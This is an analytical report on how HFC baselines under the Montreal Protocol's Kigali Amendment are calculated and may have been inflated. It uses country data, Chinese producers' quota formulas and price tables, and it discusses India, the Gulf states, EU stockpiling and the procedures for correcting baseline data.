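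The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) puts the average u for developing countries at 0.41. But its figures for 2021 and 2022 cover only about 125 countries and seem to leave out China, which has more than half of the developing countries' HCFC baseline. In 2020, when the figures covered all 147 countries, u was 0.49, still well below 0.65.

Whether the HCFC component of a baseline exceeds a country's needs also depends on the replacement refrigerant. The treaty counts a tonne of HCFC-22 as 1,810 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. A country that replaces it with a tonne of HFC-32 needs only 675. If it uses R-410A, a common blend of HFC-32 and HFC-125, it needs about 2,090, so the HCFC component falls slightly short.

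### Ethiopia's baseline step by step

Ethiopia's official figures show how the formula works:

- Its HCFC baseline is 5.5 tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. HCFC-22 has a potential of 0.055, so this is 100 tonnes of HCFC-22.
- At 1,810 tonnes of CO2-equivalent each, they come to 181,000 tonnes.
- The HCFC component is 65 per cent of that, or 117,650 tonnes.
- Average HFC use in 2020–2022 was 229,385 tonnes.
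- The sum is 347,035 tonnes, exactly the official baseline.

In 2024 Ethiopia consumed 199,749 tonnes, which left 147,286 unused. The HCFC component accounts for 80 per cent of the unused amount, and a fall in HFC use since the baseline years accounts for the rest.

Nobody could raise the 117,650 tonnes after 2016, because the HCFC baseline years were 2009 and 2010. But any inflation in those two years carried over into the HFC baselines, which few importers can have expected at the time. An extra tonne of HCFC-22 in 2009 added about 588 tonnes of CO2-equivalent to a Group 1 country's HFC baseline, which allows the equivalent of almost seven more tonnes of HFC-134a in total by the end of 2044.

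The HCFC component also gave countries less reason to inflate the other part of the baseline, their average HFC use in 2020–2022. If Ethiopia's use stayed at its 2024 level, a baseline without the component would start to restrict that use in 2035, and an extra tonne in 2020–2022 would let Ethiopia use two more tonnes by the end of 2044. With the component, the restriction would start only in 2040, and the extra tonne would allow about 0.8 of a tonne more.

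Fast growth can remove this protection. The HCFC component makes up 60 per cent of Botswana's baseline, but the country's HFC use rose from an average of 154,645 tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2020–2022 to 389,849 in 2024. The 2024 figure was 143 tonnes below Botswana's limit, which is equivalent to about 100 kilograms of HFC-134a. A Botswanan importer who foresaw such growth had a good reason to import more in the baseline years.

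### National plans that allow growth

Developing countries submit plans to the treaty's fund with targets for 2029, when Group 1's limit drops to 90 per cent of the baseline. By 2026, 69 of the 84 approved plans had targets above the country's average use in 2020–2022, according to EIA (2026).

The Environmental Investigation Agency reviewed eleven new plans the year before and found a strong correlation between the HCFC component's share of a country's baseline and the growth its plan allows. Targets ranged from 114 per cent above average 2020–2022 HFC consumption in Botswana to 5 per cent below it in Serbia, where the component is only 6 per cent of the baseline.

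Most of this correlation follows from how the baseline is calculated, so it is weak evidence of how hard each government is trying. If the HCFC component is a share s of the baseline, a 2029 target at the treaty's limit equals 0.9 / (1 − s) times average HFC use in 2020–2022. Any country whose component exceeds 10 per cent of its baseline can therefore use more HFCs in 2029 than its 2020–2022 average and still comply.

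Baselines above actual use make it hard to claim climate benefits for the plans. Almost all the approved plans would show a "climate disbenefit" if measured against countries' latest consumption, according to a paper for the fund's executive committee quoted by the campaigners. The EIA wants the fund to measure the plans against each country's average HFC use plus the HCFCs it actually consumed in 2020–2022.

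That is a sensible way to assess a plan afterwards. Using it to set the baseline would have removed much of the slack, but unlike the fixed 65 per cent, it would have rewarded delay, because every tonne of HCFCs that a country kept using in 2020–2022 would have raised its HFC limit.

### Unused room in Group 1

China's baseline is 905.1 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The country consumed 769.4 million tonnes in 2023, according to EIA's *China’s emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*, so consumption could have risen by 18 per cent before reaching the baseline. Even the 2029 limit was 45.2 million tonnes above the 2023 level, which EIA called "untenable".

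The gap between China's baseline and its actual use widened in 2024. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat reports that consumption fell 26 per cent to 572.3 million tonnes in the first year of China's national limit and quotas. If consumption stayed at that level, the limit would not bind until 2040. Production was 1,261 million tonnes against a baseline of 1,853 million, and at that level its limit would not bind until 2040 either.

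The table gives the Secretariat's figures for ten Group 1 countries, in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The last column is an upper bound on the HCFC component, calculated as if each country's whole HCFC baseline were HCFC-142b, the substance that would make the component largest.

| Country | Baseline | 2024 consumption | Unused | Unused, % of baseline | HCFC component, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
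| China | 905.1 | 572.3 | 332.8 | 37 | 445.1 |
| South Korea | 89.2 | 53.7 | 35.5 | 40 | 44.1 |
| Mexico | 77.0 | 43.6 | 33.4 | 43 | 26.5 |
| Brazil | 72.9 | 43.7 | 29.2 | 40 | 30.7 |
| Thailand | 59.3 | 32.7 | 26.6 | 45 | 21.4 |
| Türkiye | 37.1 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 49 | 12.7 |
| Nigeria | 25.0 | 24.0 | 1.0 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 21.3 | 2.7 | 18.6 | 87 | 1.5 |
| Syria | 18.2 | 4.8 | 13.3 | 73 | 3.1 |
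| South Africa | 13.8 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 29 | 8.5 |

The Secretariat's summary shows developing countries' total consumption 20 per cent below the baseline. This understates the gap, because the total includes Group 2 countries, which have no baselines yet. Group 1 consumption alone was about 38 per cent below the baseline.

In Mexico, Thailand, Türkiye, Côte d'Ivoire and Syria, the unused amount is larger than the upper bound, so the HCFC component cannot explain all of it and HFC use must have fallen since 2020–2022. Türkiye, for example, cut HCFCs early. Its environment ministry's *7. State Of Environment Report Of Türkiye* records a fall in the country's import quota from 13,200 tonnes in 2009 to 100 tonnes in 2020, so almost all of its HCFC component was surplus to the HCFCs it still used. Even so, at least 5.4 million tonnes of its unused amount came from lower HFC use.

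War and economic collapse might explain some of Syria's drop, but Côte d'Ivoire's has no such obvious explanation. Côte d'Ivoire must have reported average HFC consumption of at least 19.8 million tonnes for 2020–2022, about seven times what it reported for 2024. Inflated reports, an honest mistake or a burst of real imports would all produce this pattern.

Unused room under a limit also does not necessarily mean that the limit has no effect, since it can discourage firms from expanding before they reach it. Figures for a single year can also mislead. Brazil's consumption rose to 56.9 million tonnes in 2025, which cut its unused room from 40 to 22 per cent of the baseline.

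### The pandemic and the three-year average

The COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, Group 1's first baseline year. Suppose a country normally uses 100 tonnes of HFCs a year but used only 40 that year. Its three-year average falls to 80 tonnes, 20 per cent below normal. The HCFC component makes the percentage drop in the baseline smaller. If that component is 50 tonnes, the baseline falls from 150 to 130 tonnes, or 13 per cent.

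A single reporting error can distort a baseline more than a lockdown. Belize reported 73,601 tonnes for 2020, 1,137,903 for 2021 and 121,648 for 2022, and later asked to correct the 2021 figure to 112,035. The error made its three-year average about four times the corrected one. Belize was 75 per cent below its limit in 2024 under the uncorrected baseline, but would have been about 24 per cent below under the corrected one.

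The pandemic's effect on worldwide HFC use is hard to isolate. Countries' reported imports of all the chemicals the treaty controls rose from 478,000 tonnes in 2020 to 537,000 in 2021 and 663,000 in 2022. A slump and recovery could explain this rise, but so could ordinary growth or countries importing extra to raise their baselines. The totals also include gases other than HFCs.

In July 2023 the parties had before them a proposal to adjust the HFC baselines of certain developing countries affected by the pandemic. That autumn they adopted a milder decision on the pandemic's effects (IISD, 2023). Decision XXXV/16, published by the Ozone Secretariat, leaves the baselines unchanged but tells the committee that reviews compliance to wait for 2026 data before judging the HFC consumption of eight countries, including Botswana, Cuba, Mauritius, Moldova, Mongolia, Saint Lucia and Turkmenistan. The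 countries must still make "every effort" to stay within their limits.

Most of these countries have not needed the relief so far. Saint Lucia exceeded its limit by 25 per cent in 2024 and Mongolia by 19 per cent in 2025, but Botswana, Cuba, Mauritius and Turkmenistan stayed within theirs in both years. Cuba and Moldova were far below their limits in 2024. Turkmenistan's use in 2024 was at least 20 per cent lower than its average for the supposedly depressed baseline years, and it fell another two thirds in 2025.

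The decision may offer too little to Saint Lucia and Mongolia, since it postpones a judgement while a low baseline reduces every later limit. But a new baseline would have had to use different years. If the parties had let the eight countries replace 2020 with 2024, for example, extra purchases in 2024 would also have raised the limit.

### Industrialised countries and the years 2011–2013

Industrialised countries' HFC baselines have a smaller HCFC component, which is based on HCFC figures from 1989. The amendment (UK government, 2024) limits these countries' HFC consumption to 90 per cent of the baseline from 2019 and 60 per cent from 2024.

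The European Union's HFC consumption fell by 38 per cent in 2018, to 46 per cent below the limit that took effect in 2019, according to the industry guide *Regulations affecting HFCs*. An EU law had capped HFC sales since 2015 and lowered the cap by about a third in 2018, which readily explains the drop.

This slack arose partly because the early law reduced consumption after the baseline years were over, so the baseline did not fall with it. In 2018 the EU was using about 49 per cent of its baseline. If 2018 had been the base year, these early cuts would have lowered the EU's 2024 limit from 60 per cent of the present baseline to about 29 per cent. The EU used 24 per cent in 2024, so it would still have complied, but with little to spare.

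All the countries below have the same HFC baseline years, so comparing them helps separate the two causes. The percentages come from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's consumption figures and the treaty's limits.

| Party | 2024 consumption, % of baseline | 2024 limit, % of baseline | Distance below limit, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 21 | 60 | 66 |
| European Union | 24 | 60 | 60 |
| Japan | 36 | 60 | 39 |
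| Russia | 70 | 95 | 26 |
| United States | 57 | 60 | 5 |

The UK was an EU member when the sales cap began and kept a similar one after leaving. In the United States, where the federal phase-down uses the treaty's percentages, consumption was just under the limit. Old baseline years alone do not seem to create a large gap between the limit and consumption, and most of the gap in the EU and the UK probably comes from their stricter laws. Russia's gap almost disappeared in 2025, when its limit fell to 65 per cent of the baseline and its consumption was 63 per cent.

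For American production, by contrast, old baseline years do appear to explain part of the gap between the baseline and actual output. Ravindran and Aggarwal of CEEW, an Indian research group, criticised a proposed baseline of 375 million tonnes, which was 157 million above output in 2019. (After later corrections, the official figure is 382 million.) The federal phase-down law cannot explain that gap, because Congress did not pass it until December 2020. The HCFC component could account for at most about 83 million tonnes. If the reported figures are right, the other 74 million or more reflects a fall in production after the baseline years of 2011–2013.

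American factories may have lost sales to imports or moved to gases with a smaller warming effect. By 2024 they were making 127 million tonnes, against a production limit of 229 million. They could have made another 102 million for export without exceeding the national limits on production or consumption, because exports do not count as American consumption.

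## What producers did during the HFC baseline years

Chemical plants in China make about 70 per cent of the world's HFCs and export roughly half of their output, according to an energy specialist quoted in Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. Their owners had already been through the HCFC baseline years of 2009–2010, after which the Chinese government gave each producer a quota. China Chemical Reporter, a trade magazine, noted in August 2020 that refrigerant prices had risen sharply as supply tightened. Producers could reasonably expect HFC quotas to be based on their output in 2020–2022, although the government did not publish a formula until 2023.

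### New plants before 2020

The three gases that matter most here are HFC-32, which home air conditioners use; HFC-134a, the main gas in car air conditioners; and HFC-125, which goes into blends such as R-410A. Sinolink Securities (国金证券, 2024), a Chinese broker, estimates that HFC-32 production capacity more than doubled between 2015 and 2020. Producers added most of the new capacity in 2017–2019, just after the Kigali meeting.

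| Gas | Capacity in 2015, tonnes a year | Capacity in 2020 | Average output, 2020–2022 | Output as % of 2020 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-32 | 220,000 | 460,000 | 240,000 | 52 |
| HFC-125 | 230,000 | 357,000 | 166,000 | 46 |
| HFC-134a | 210,000 | 372,000 | 215,000 | 58 |

The output figures are inferred from the first quotas for 2024, which the environment ministry based on average output in the baseline years. The HFC-32 total comes from Guosen Securities (国信证券, 2024). The other two are calculated from one producer's quotas and its share of the national total, as given by Ma (马, 2024) of Ping An Securities.

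In 2019, China added 80,000 tonnes a year of HFC-32 capacity, 60,000 of HFC-125 and 30,000 of HFC-134a. According to China Chemical Reporter, some producers rushed construction to have the plants running before the baseline period began. Construction continued after that. Tang, Zhang and Xing (2024), in *制冷剂* ("Refrigerants"), report that HFC-32 capacity rose from 310,000 tonnes in 2018 to 510,000 in 2022, when output was 255,000.

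Firms added 200,000 tonnes of HFC-32 capacity in four years and ended up using half of their total HFC-32 capacity. Demand explains some of the building but can't easily explain all of it. Air-conditioner makers had been moving from HCFC-22 to HFC-32 since 2012, and the HCFC limits were tightening. Chinese producers also had a record of building too early. Sinolink puts total HFC capacity at about 750,000 tonnes by 2014, two years before anyone knew the HFC baseline years, and describes a long slump that drove some small plants out of the market.

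### What firms and the ministry said about motives

Sanmei (三美股份, 2022), one of China's largest HFC producers, wrote in its 2021 annual report that companies had expanded and supplied more gas in the hope of obtaining larger HFC quotas, which put heavy pressure on the market. Sanmei (2023) repeated this a year later, describing the competition for quotas in 2022 as fierce, with excess capacity and weak prices.

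In 2023 China's environment ministry (生态环境部) circulated a draft quota plan. In an explanatory note, the ministry reported, based on an industry survey, that producers had kept HFCs in ample supply during the baseline years to raise their production quotas. It decided to hold back part of the quota that the treaty allowed to avoid making the oversupply worse.

These statements are the best evidence of baseline inflation in the treaty's history. The EPA could only infer a motive for American importers in 2021, but here a producer described the motive in its own industry and the government confirmed it. Neither had an obvious reason to invent it, though oversupply gave the ministry a convenient argument for a cautious first allocation. The producer and the ministry did not estimate the extra output.

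The ministry also described domestic and export prices in those years as fairly stable, which doesn't match Sanmei's accounts. The company's average refrigerant price rose by 57 per cent in 2021, and by the last quarter of 2022 it was a third lower than a year earlier.

### Did firms sell at a loss?

Producers probably sold HFC-32 at a loss for part of the baseline period. Sinolink calculates that its price fell below the cost of its raw materials in the second half of 2020, and that profits on it stayed very low through 2022. Sinolink attributes this to producers' competition for quotas. Air-conditioner makers are few and large, so they could also bargain hard on price.

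Raw material costs give a rough check on the margins. Factories make HFC-32 by reacting dichloromethane with hydrogen fluoride, and each tonne of HFC-32 requires at least 1.63 tonnes of dichloromethane and 0.77 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride. The table applies Sanmei's reported prices to these quantities.

| Period | Sanmei's average refrigerant price, yuan per tonne | Minimum materials for a tonne of HFC-32, yuan |
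|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15,024 | 8,200 |
| 2021 | 23,539 | 12,300 |
| 2022 | 25,794 | 12,300 |
| First quarter of 2022 | 30,744 | 14,200 |
| First quarter of 2023 | 21,968 | 10,000 |

The middle column covers all of Sanmei's refrigerants, some of which sell for much more than HFC-32, so subtracting one column from the other does not give a profit margin. HFC-32 sold for about 13,000 yuan a tonne at the start of 2023. A producer who sold at that price but bought materials at early-2022 prices would have lost money even before paying for energy or wages. Sanmei makes its own hydrogen fluoride, so its real costs were lower.

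HFC-134a was a milder case. Sinolink describes small profits or losses from 2021, yet Chinese factories used 58 per cent of their HFC-134a capacity in 2022, up from 43 or 44 per cent earlier. There were ordinary reasons for the increase, as car sales were growing and customers of foreign factories disrupted by the pandemic turned to China.

HFC-125 became more profitable for part of the period. The United States opened an anti-dumping investigation into Chinese HFC-125 in early 2021, and buyers rushed to import it before any duties took effect. American firms were also stockpiling ahead of US limits on HFCs. These purchases added to Chinese output in two baseline years, so American stockpiling probably helped raise China's baseline.

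No company in these filings reported an overall loss. Sanmei's net profit fell by two thirds to 222 million yuan in 2020, but recovered to 536 million in 2021 and was 486 million in 2022. In 2022 the gross margin on refrigerants was 15.4 per cent at Sanmei, 9.4 per cent at its competitor Yonghe and 8.6 per cent at Juhua, a larger producer. These margins include HCFCs, which quotas had already made scarce and profitable, so HCFC profits could have offset losses on HFC-32. It is fair to say that firms sold some HFC-32 at a loss during the contest, but not that HFC producers as a whole lost money for three years.

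Wang and Wang (2023), in *第三代制冷剂配额锁定基期结束，行业拐点临近*, a report for Pacific Securities, date the steep fall in prices to 2019, before the baseline years, though they also describe frequent price cuts to win quotas. Sales in 2019 could not raise a baseline, but new plants were opening that year, and firms may have wanted to secure customers before output began to count. The pandemic then depressed demand in 2020. In late 2021 prices rose sharply but briefly because government limits on energy use made raw materials scarce. Sanmei earned 55 per cent of that year's profit in the last quarter.

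Appliance and car production grew too slowly to account for the extra gas. In 2022 China made 1.8 per cent more room air conditioners and 3.4 per cent more cars than in 2021, but 3.6 per cent fewer refrigerators and 23 per cent fewer freezers. Sanmei's reported refrigerant output rose by 16 per cent and its sales to outside customers by 10 per cent. Exports and the repair trade could have absorbed some of the increase. Sanmei's reported output of 188,000 tonnes is too high, because its single gases add up to only about 137,000 tonnes. It apparently counted gas a second time when it went into blends.

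### The ministry's quota formula

In its draft plan for 2024, the environment ministry gave each producer a quota for each gas equal to its own average output in the baseline years:

Q = (P2020 + P2021 + P2022) / 3

P is the firm's output of that gas, as verified by outside auditors. The first-year quotas excluded most of the HCFC component of China's baseline. An extra tonne produced in 2022 therefore raised the producer's annual quota by a third of a tonne without reducing its competitors' quotas.

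A second formula limited how much of the quota a firm could sell within China:

domestic quota = Q − R × E

E is the country's average annual exports of the gas, and R is the firm's share of national output. Chinese firms made about 239,600 tonnes of HFC-32 a year in the baseline period and exported about 97,600 tonnes of it. Sanmei's share was 11.6 per cent, so it could sell 16,459 tonnes of its 27,779-tonne quota at home.

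The formula does not account for where a firm sold its gas. A company that had exported all its extra HFC-32 would still receive 59 per cent of the resulting quota as a right to sell in China. Firms that couldn't find buyers at home could export at low prices without reducing their later allocation.

The plan also gave quotas only to plants that started up by 31 December 2022. The owner of a later plant had to obtain a quota from another producer. A firm that had dismantled its plant, or used it to make ozone-depleting chemicals illegally, received no quota.

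Firms could convert some quota from one gas to another, such as a tonne of HFC-125 into 5.2 tonnes of HFC-32, provided the total in CO2-equivalent did not rise. In 2024 a firm could use such conversions to increase its quota for any gas by at most 10 per cent. The ceiling for 2026 is 30 per cent, according to SunSirs' *2026 Production Quotas for Second- and Third-Generation Refrigerants Issued in China* (2025). The higher ceiling makes extra baseline output of the strongest greenhouse gases more useful than it first appeared.

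China could have used the 2020–2022 total to set its national limit and an earlier period to divide that limit among firms. The American rule is close to this, with allowances based on firms' best years from 2011 to 2019. Recent output affected only eligibility, since a firm had to have produced or imported HFCs in 2021 or 2022 to qualify, according to EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*. Announcing such a rule early in China would have removed most of firms' own incentive to flood the market, but it would have disadvantaged producers that had grown since 2016.

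### After the baseline years ended

In 2023, producers could no longer raise their future quotas by making more, and no quotas yet limited their output. Sinolink estimates that China's output of HFC-32 and HFC-125 fell by 5 per cent that year and its output of HFC-134a by 6 per cent, while margins on HFC-32 and HFC-134a recovered quickly. It concludes that firms had gone back to producing for profit.

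The fall is consistent with baseline inflation, but it was small. Huatai Research (华泰研究, 2023) had calculated that Chinese output exceeded demand by 283,000 tonnes in 2022 and expected the surplus to shrink to 93,000 tonnes in 2023. A fall of 5 or 6 per cent in the three main gases comes to roughly 35,000 tonnes, an eighth of the estimated 2022 surplus. It seems most likely that the original estimate was too high, but demand may instead have grown very quickly, or firms may have gone on overproducing with no quota to gain.

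Cheaper materials also helped margins. The minimum materials needed to make a tonne of HFC-32 cost about 4,200 yuan less in early 2023 than a year earlier, so producers would have earned more even if the contest had continued. The recovery was uneven. Yonghe's gross margin on all its products fell from 18.5 per cent in 2022 to 14.6 per cent in 2023, then rose to 17.7 per cent in 2024, according to credit analysts (马, 宋 and 王, 2025).

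Yonghe's fluorocarbon output seems to have risen by about a tenth in 2023, although the company may have changed which products it counts. Some buyers were probably stocking up, which would explain why China's HFC consumption was a third higher in 2023 (769.4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, according to EIA) than in 2024.

Quotas began in January 2024. The prices below come from Guosen, with the earlier ones worked out from its percentage changes.

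| Gas | Start of 2023, yuan per tonne | Start of 2024 | 18 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-32 | 13,000 | 16,750 | 34,500 |
| HFC-125 | 28,000 | 27,000 | 29,000 |
| HFC-134a | 23,500 | 27,000 | 32,500 |

Competing for quota turned out to be very profitable for HFC-32, whose price doubled in less than nine months. Each extra tonne produced in 2022 earned a third of a tonne of quota a year. If costs stayed level, the price rise since early 2023 made that quota worth about 7,200 yuan more a year, so a firm that had lost 3,000 yuan on the tonne would recover the loss in about five months at those prices. For HFC-125, the equivalent gain is only about 300 yuan a year.

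Yonghe was one of the firms that earned more from less gas. In 2024 its fluorocarbon output fell by 18 per cent and its sales volume by 9 per cent, but Yonghe (永和股份, 2025) reported that its fluorocarbon revenue rose by 4 per cent. It told shareholders that it now produced strictly within its quotas. By the third quarter of 2025 its gross margin had reached 27.4 per cent, according to the broker's note *制冷剂走势偏强，25Q3 业绩保持增长* (2025). According to the same note, the contract price of HFC-32 for large air-conditioner makers was 19 per cent higher in the fourth quarter than in the third.

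The doubling complicates the case for baseline inflation. The first HFC-32 quota equalled average output in 2020–2022. If much of that output had exceeded demand, a quota of the same size should have been ample and the price should have stayed low. Instead, the ministry kept raising the quota, which reached 281,500 tonnes for 2026, 17 per cent more than at the start of 2024. CHEAA, the Chinese household appliance association, says the latest increase is meant to ease supply and steady prices.

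The extra HFC-32 produced in 2020–2022 may have been real overproduction at the time and still have left firms with quotas that proved too small two years later, as demand caught up. Air-conditioner factories raised their output sharply in the spring of 2024, helped by hot weather and subsidies for replacing old appliances. Market power also played a part. Because no new producers could enter, existing ones could hold out for higher prices, and the 2025 broker's note describes producers and traders as reluctant to sell.

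HFC-32 became scarce even though China as a whole stayed far below its treaty limit. This happened mainly because the ministry held back the HCFC component, so firms' quotas added up to much less than China was allowed to produce.

### What emissions can and cannot confirm

Atmospheric measurements provide a check that does not depend on company records. Xiaoyi Hu and colleagues used observations from Changdao, a station in northern China near many of the country's fluorochemical plants. They estimated that Chinese emissions of HFC-125, HFC-134a and HFC-143a rose from 7.1 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2005 to 206.4 million in 2022, according to IIR's summary, *China's HFC emissions account for more than 20% of global emissions*. Growth averaged about 22 per cent a year.

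The estimate confirms that HFC use in China had been growing fast since long before the baseline years. It says little about output in 2020–2022, because most HFCs do not reach the air in the year a factory makes them. They sit inside a sealed air conditioner or refrigerator and escape slowly through leaks, or when somebody repairs or scraps the machine. Emissions in a given year depend on the gas that has built up in equipment:

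emissions = share released each year × gas held in equipment

Suppose machines release 10 per cent of their gas a year, and Chinese firms sold an extra 30,000 tonnes of HFC-134a at home in 2022. Even if all of it went into machines in January, emissions that year would rise by only 3,000 tonnes, or 4.3 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. That is 2 per cent of Hu and colleagues' total and would be hard to detect in one year's measurements. Any gas still in storage tanks would add almost nothing to emissions.

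Exports widen the gap between China's production and its emissions, since a tonne of HFC-134a sold to Brazil leaks in Brazil. Judging by the 2024 quotas, Chinese factories made roughly 1,090 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent of the three gases a year in 2020–2022, so emissions in 2022 were about a fifth of annual production. That ratio is normal for a country that exports heavily and is still filling new machines, so it does not suggest that firms reported production that never happened.

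The estimate also leaves out HFC-32, the gas with the strongest evidence of baseline inflation. If extra HFC-32 went into air conditioners in 2020–2022, most of it would reach the atmosphere in later years.

### The Chinese government's part

The evidence that Chinese officials wanted a higher baseline is much weaker than the evidence about firms, and several of the officials' decisions worked against a higher baseline. On 28 December 2021, the environment ministry announced a freeze on new capacity for five of the most common HFCs. The freeze took effect four days later, two years before the treaty limit did. The five gases made up more than three quarters of Chinese HFC production, according to Inside Climate News.

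However, the freeze came too late to prevent much baseline inflation. Two of the three baseline years were over, and projects that already had approved environmental assessments could go ahead. Existing HFC-32 plants were also running at about half capacity, so their owners could have doubled output without building anything.

When the baseline period ended, the ministry sent outside auditors and technical experts to check the baseline-year data of every HFC producer in the country. Such an audit would catch a firm that reported gas it had never made, but not one that had made extra gas to raise its baseline. The ministry counted that extra gas in full, even though it had identified the motive.

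China did benefit from the result. The HCFC component accounts for at most 672 million tonnes of its production baseline of 1,853 million, so its average HFC output must have been at least 1,181 million. If a tenth of that output was extra, it raised the baseline by about 118 million tonnes, or 6 per cent, and added some 1.9 billion tonnes to the amount China may produce by the end of 2044. The tenth is only an illustration, and China may never use most of the added allowance.

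Producers expected quotas to follow output, and officials did not tell them otherwise, so a government that wanted higher output would hardly have needed to do anything. The officials' silence may have been deliberate policy, but the ministry had also used much the same approach since 1999 and may have seen no reason to change it. Nothing in the ministry's published documents suggests that officials asked firms to produce more.

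### India and the Gulf states

Group 2's baseline years end on 31 December 2026. India is the group's main producer, and its firms have had more than ten years to prepare. They can also see that the Chinese producers that expanded early now hold valuable quotas.

Indian companies, including SRF and Navin Fluorine, have built new HFC-32 capacity since the Kigali meeting. The timing is consistent with an attempt to inflate India's baseline, but there are also good commercial reasons for the plants. Few Indian homes had an air conditioner in 2016, and sales have grown quickly. In December 2021, India also imposed anti-dumping duties on Chinese HFC-32, which protected local producers from the cheap gas that China sold during its own baseline years.

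Prices make the Indian case harder to judge than the Chinese one. HFC-32 was cheap during China's baseline years, so firms that kept expanding needed a reason other than immediate profit. During India's baseline years, China, the world's largest producer, has been working under quotas, and CHEAA reports that HFC prices rose steadily in 2024 and 2025. An Indian firm with spare capacity would have used it heavily in those years even if they didn't count toward a baseline.

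When India's cabinet approved ratification of the Kigali Amendment in August 2021, it promised to develop a national phase-down strategy by 2023 and to amend regulations by the middle of 2024. The effect on producers depends on how the government divides the national limit among them. If it bases quotas on each firm's output in 2024–2026, as China did with output in 2020–2022, Indian firms will have had the same reason to expand as Chinese firms. If it uses earlier years or auctions the quotas, a firm that produced more than it could sell profitably will have wasted money.

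The Gulf states depend on imports, so only their consumption baselines can be inflated. A trader in Dubai, for example, could import a cylinder in December 2026, raising the national baseline, then store the gas for a little over a year and sell it after the freeze begins in January 2028. The trader would lose only the cost of storage and the interest on the purchase price. Because the same purchase would inflate the baseline and add to a stockpile, import figures could not be used to tell the two apart.

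Price and supply limit this. HFC-32 has been expensive since 2024, so holding a large stock ties up a lot of money and risks a loss if the price falls. Most of the available gas comes from China, whose producers now have quotas for their total output. Gas that other countries would have imported could still have gone to the Gulf without any increase in Chinese production.

Group 2 was already a sizeable consumer at the start of its baseline period. The Ozone Secretariat's totals for 2024 imply that its ten members used a little over a fifth of all the HFCs that developing countries consumed. But the figures needed to test for inflation do not exist yet:

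- Full-year output and imports for 2026, which governments have until the end of September 2027 to report
- The official baselines, which depend on those reports
- Output and imports in 2027, the one year between the baseline period and the freeze

The third will be the most informative. If Indian output falls in 2027 while prices stay high and air-conditioner sales keep growing, an innocent explanation will be hard to find. Continued growth in output would suggest that the new plants were serving real demand, although stockpiling before 2028 could produce the same result. Group 2's firms have a clear incentive, but there is currently no good evidence that they acted on it. For its governments, there isn't even indirect evidence of the kind that exists for China.

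### Stockpiling in the European Union before 2015

European importers also bought far more HFCs than usual just before January 2015, when the EU began capping the amount companies could put on the market, but these purchases could not have raised their quotas. The April 2014 law that set the cap based the first company quotas on average sales in 2009–2012. The European Commission had proposed the law in November 2012, when the last of those years was almost over.

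EU imports of HFCs jumped in 2014, but they could not increase an importer's later quotas. Quotas for 2015–2017 were based on 2009–2012. The law then had the Commission recalculate companies' reference figures every three years, starting with sales made in 2015, so 2014 fell between the two periods. A company that had not traded HFCs in 2009–2012 also gained nothing by starting in 2014, because newcomers drew on a separate reserve.

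Companies that could afford to store HFCs had a strong reason to buy them before European quotas took effect, whichever years the law used as a reference. Importers needed no quota for gas they put on the market in December 2014, and its owners could use or resell it years later. The European cap fell to 93 per cent of its starting level in 2016 and to 63 per cent in 2018, and HFC prices in Europe rose steeply as the second cut approached.

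Growing demand for cooling is a poor explanation for a jump confined to the year before the cap. The replacement of HCFCs doesn't explain it either, because Europe had largely finished replacing them in new equipment years earlier. The pandemic, which makes the figures for China and for American importers harder to interpret, began six years later.

European buying peaked in the last year before the limit, whereas China's glut came during the baseline years. Chinese output of the three main gases slipped in 2023, the last year in which firms could produce without a quota. If Chinese producers had mainly wanted to build up stocks, they would have had the most reason to run their plants hard that year.

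## Reporting and correcting baseline data

A government builds its baseline figures from two sets of records. Chemical producers report how much of each gas they made, used as feedstock or destroyed, while traders and customs officers report what crossed the border. EPA's *2022 Expanded HFC Data* gives the full calculation for the United States in 2022:

| Step | Tonnes of HFCs |
|---|---|
| Gross production | 151,980 |
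| Minus feedstock | 17,150 |
| Minus gas destroyed | 923 |
| **Production** | 133,907 |
| Plus imports of new gas | 53,377 |
| Minus exports of new gas | 28,032 |
| **Consumption** | 159,252 |

US production came to 179.7 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent and consumption to 254.4 million. Of the 923 tonnes destroyed, 740 were HFC-23, each tonne of which counts as 14,800 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. If the EPA had not subtracted the destroyed tonnes, reported production would have been 6 per cent higher.

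Blends are another common source of error. R-410A is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125, so ten tonnes of it count as 20,875 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. If a customs officer records the shipment as HFC-32, it counts as only 6,750.

### Deadlines and best estimates

Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol requires a country to report its baseline-year data within six months of ratifying an amendment, and each later year's data by 30 September of the following year. To calculate the HFC baseline, the Secretariat converts the reported tonnes to CO2-equivalent, averages the baseline years and adds the HCFC component.

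Most countries report on time. By the September deadline, 170 of the 198 parties had reported their data for 2024, and 194 had done so by the end of October, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). Countries that have just ratified the Kigali Amendment are late more often. As of July 2026, six of them, including Saudi Arabia, had missed the six-month deadline for some or all of their HFC baseline data.

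Under Article 7, a country that has no actual data submits its best possible estimate. Estimates matter most for past baseline years, because a government that did not license imports in 2011 cannot count them now. It has to estimate them from the equipment in use. Suppose a country had 100,000 air conditioners, each holding a kilogram of gas. Repairs would have needed 10 tonnes of gas a year if the units leaked 10 per cent annually and 15 tonnes if they leaked 15 per cent, so a small difference in the assumed leak rate raises the estimate by half.

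The treaty does not require invoices with a first report. A country that wants to change its figures later usually needs them.

### How a country changes its baseline

In 2001 the parties agreed, in decision XIII/15, that a country wanting to change its baseline data must apply to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten countries that reviews compliance. The committee works with the Secretariat and the treaty's fund to check the request, and the full meeting of the parties makes the final decision.

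The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/19*, from 2003, sets out the evidence a country must provide to change its baseline data. The country must identify the year with incorrect data, give a new figure, and explain why the old one was wrong and the new one is right. Supporting documents can include invoices, customs papers from the country or its trading partners, surveys, and data on economic growth and the industries concerned. The decision allows for cases where the original papers no longer exist. If the Implementation Committee still has doubts, the country can invite a committee representative to visit.

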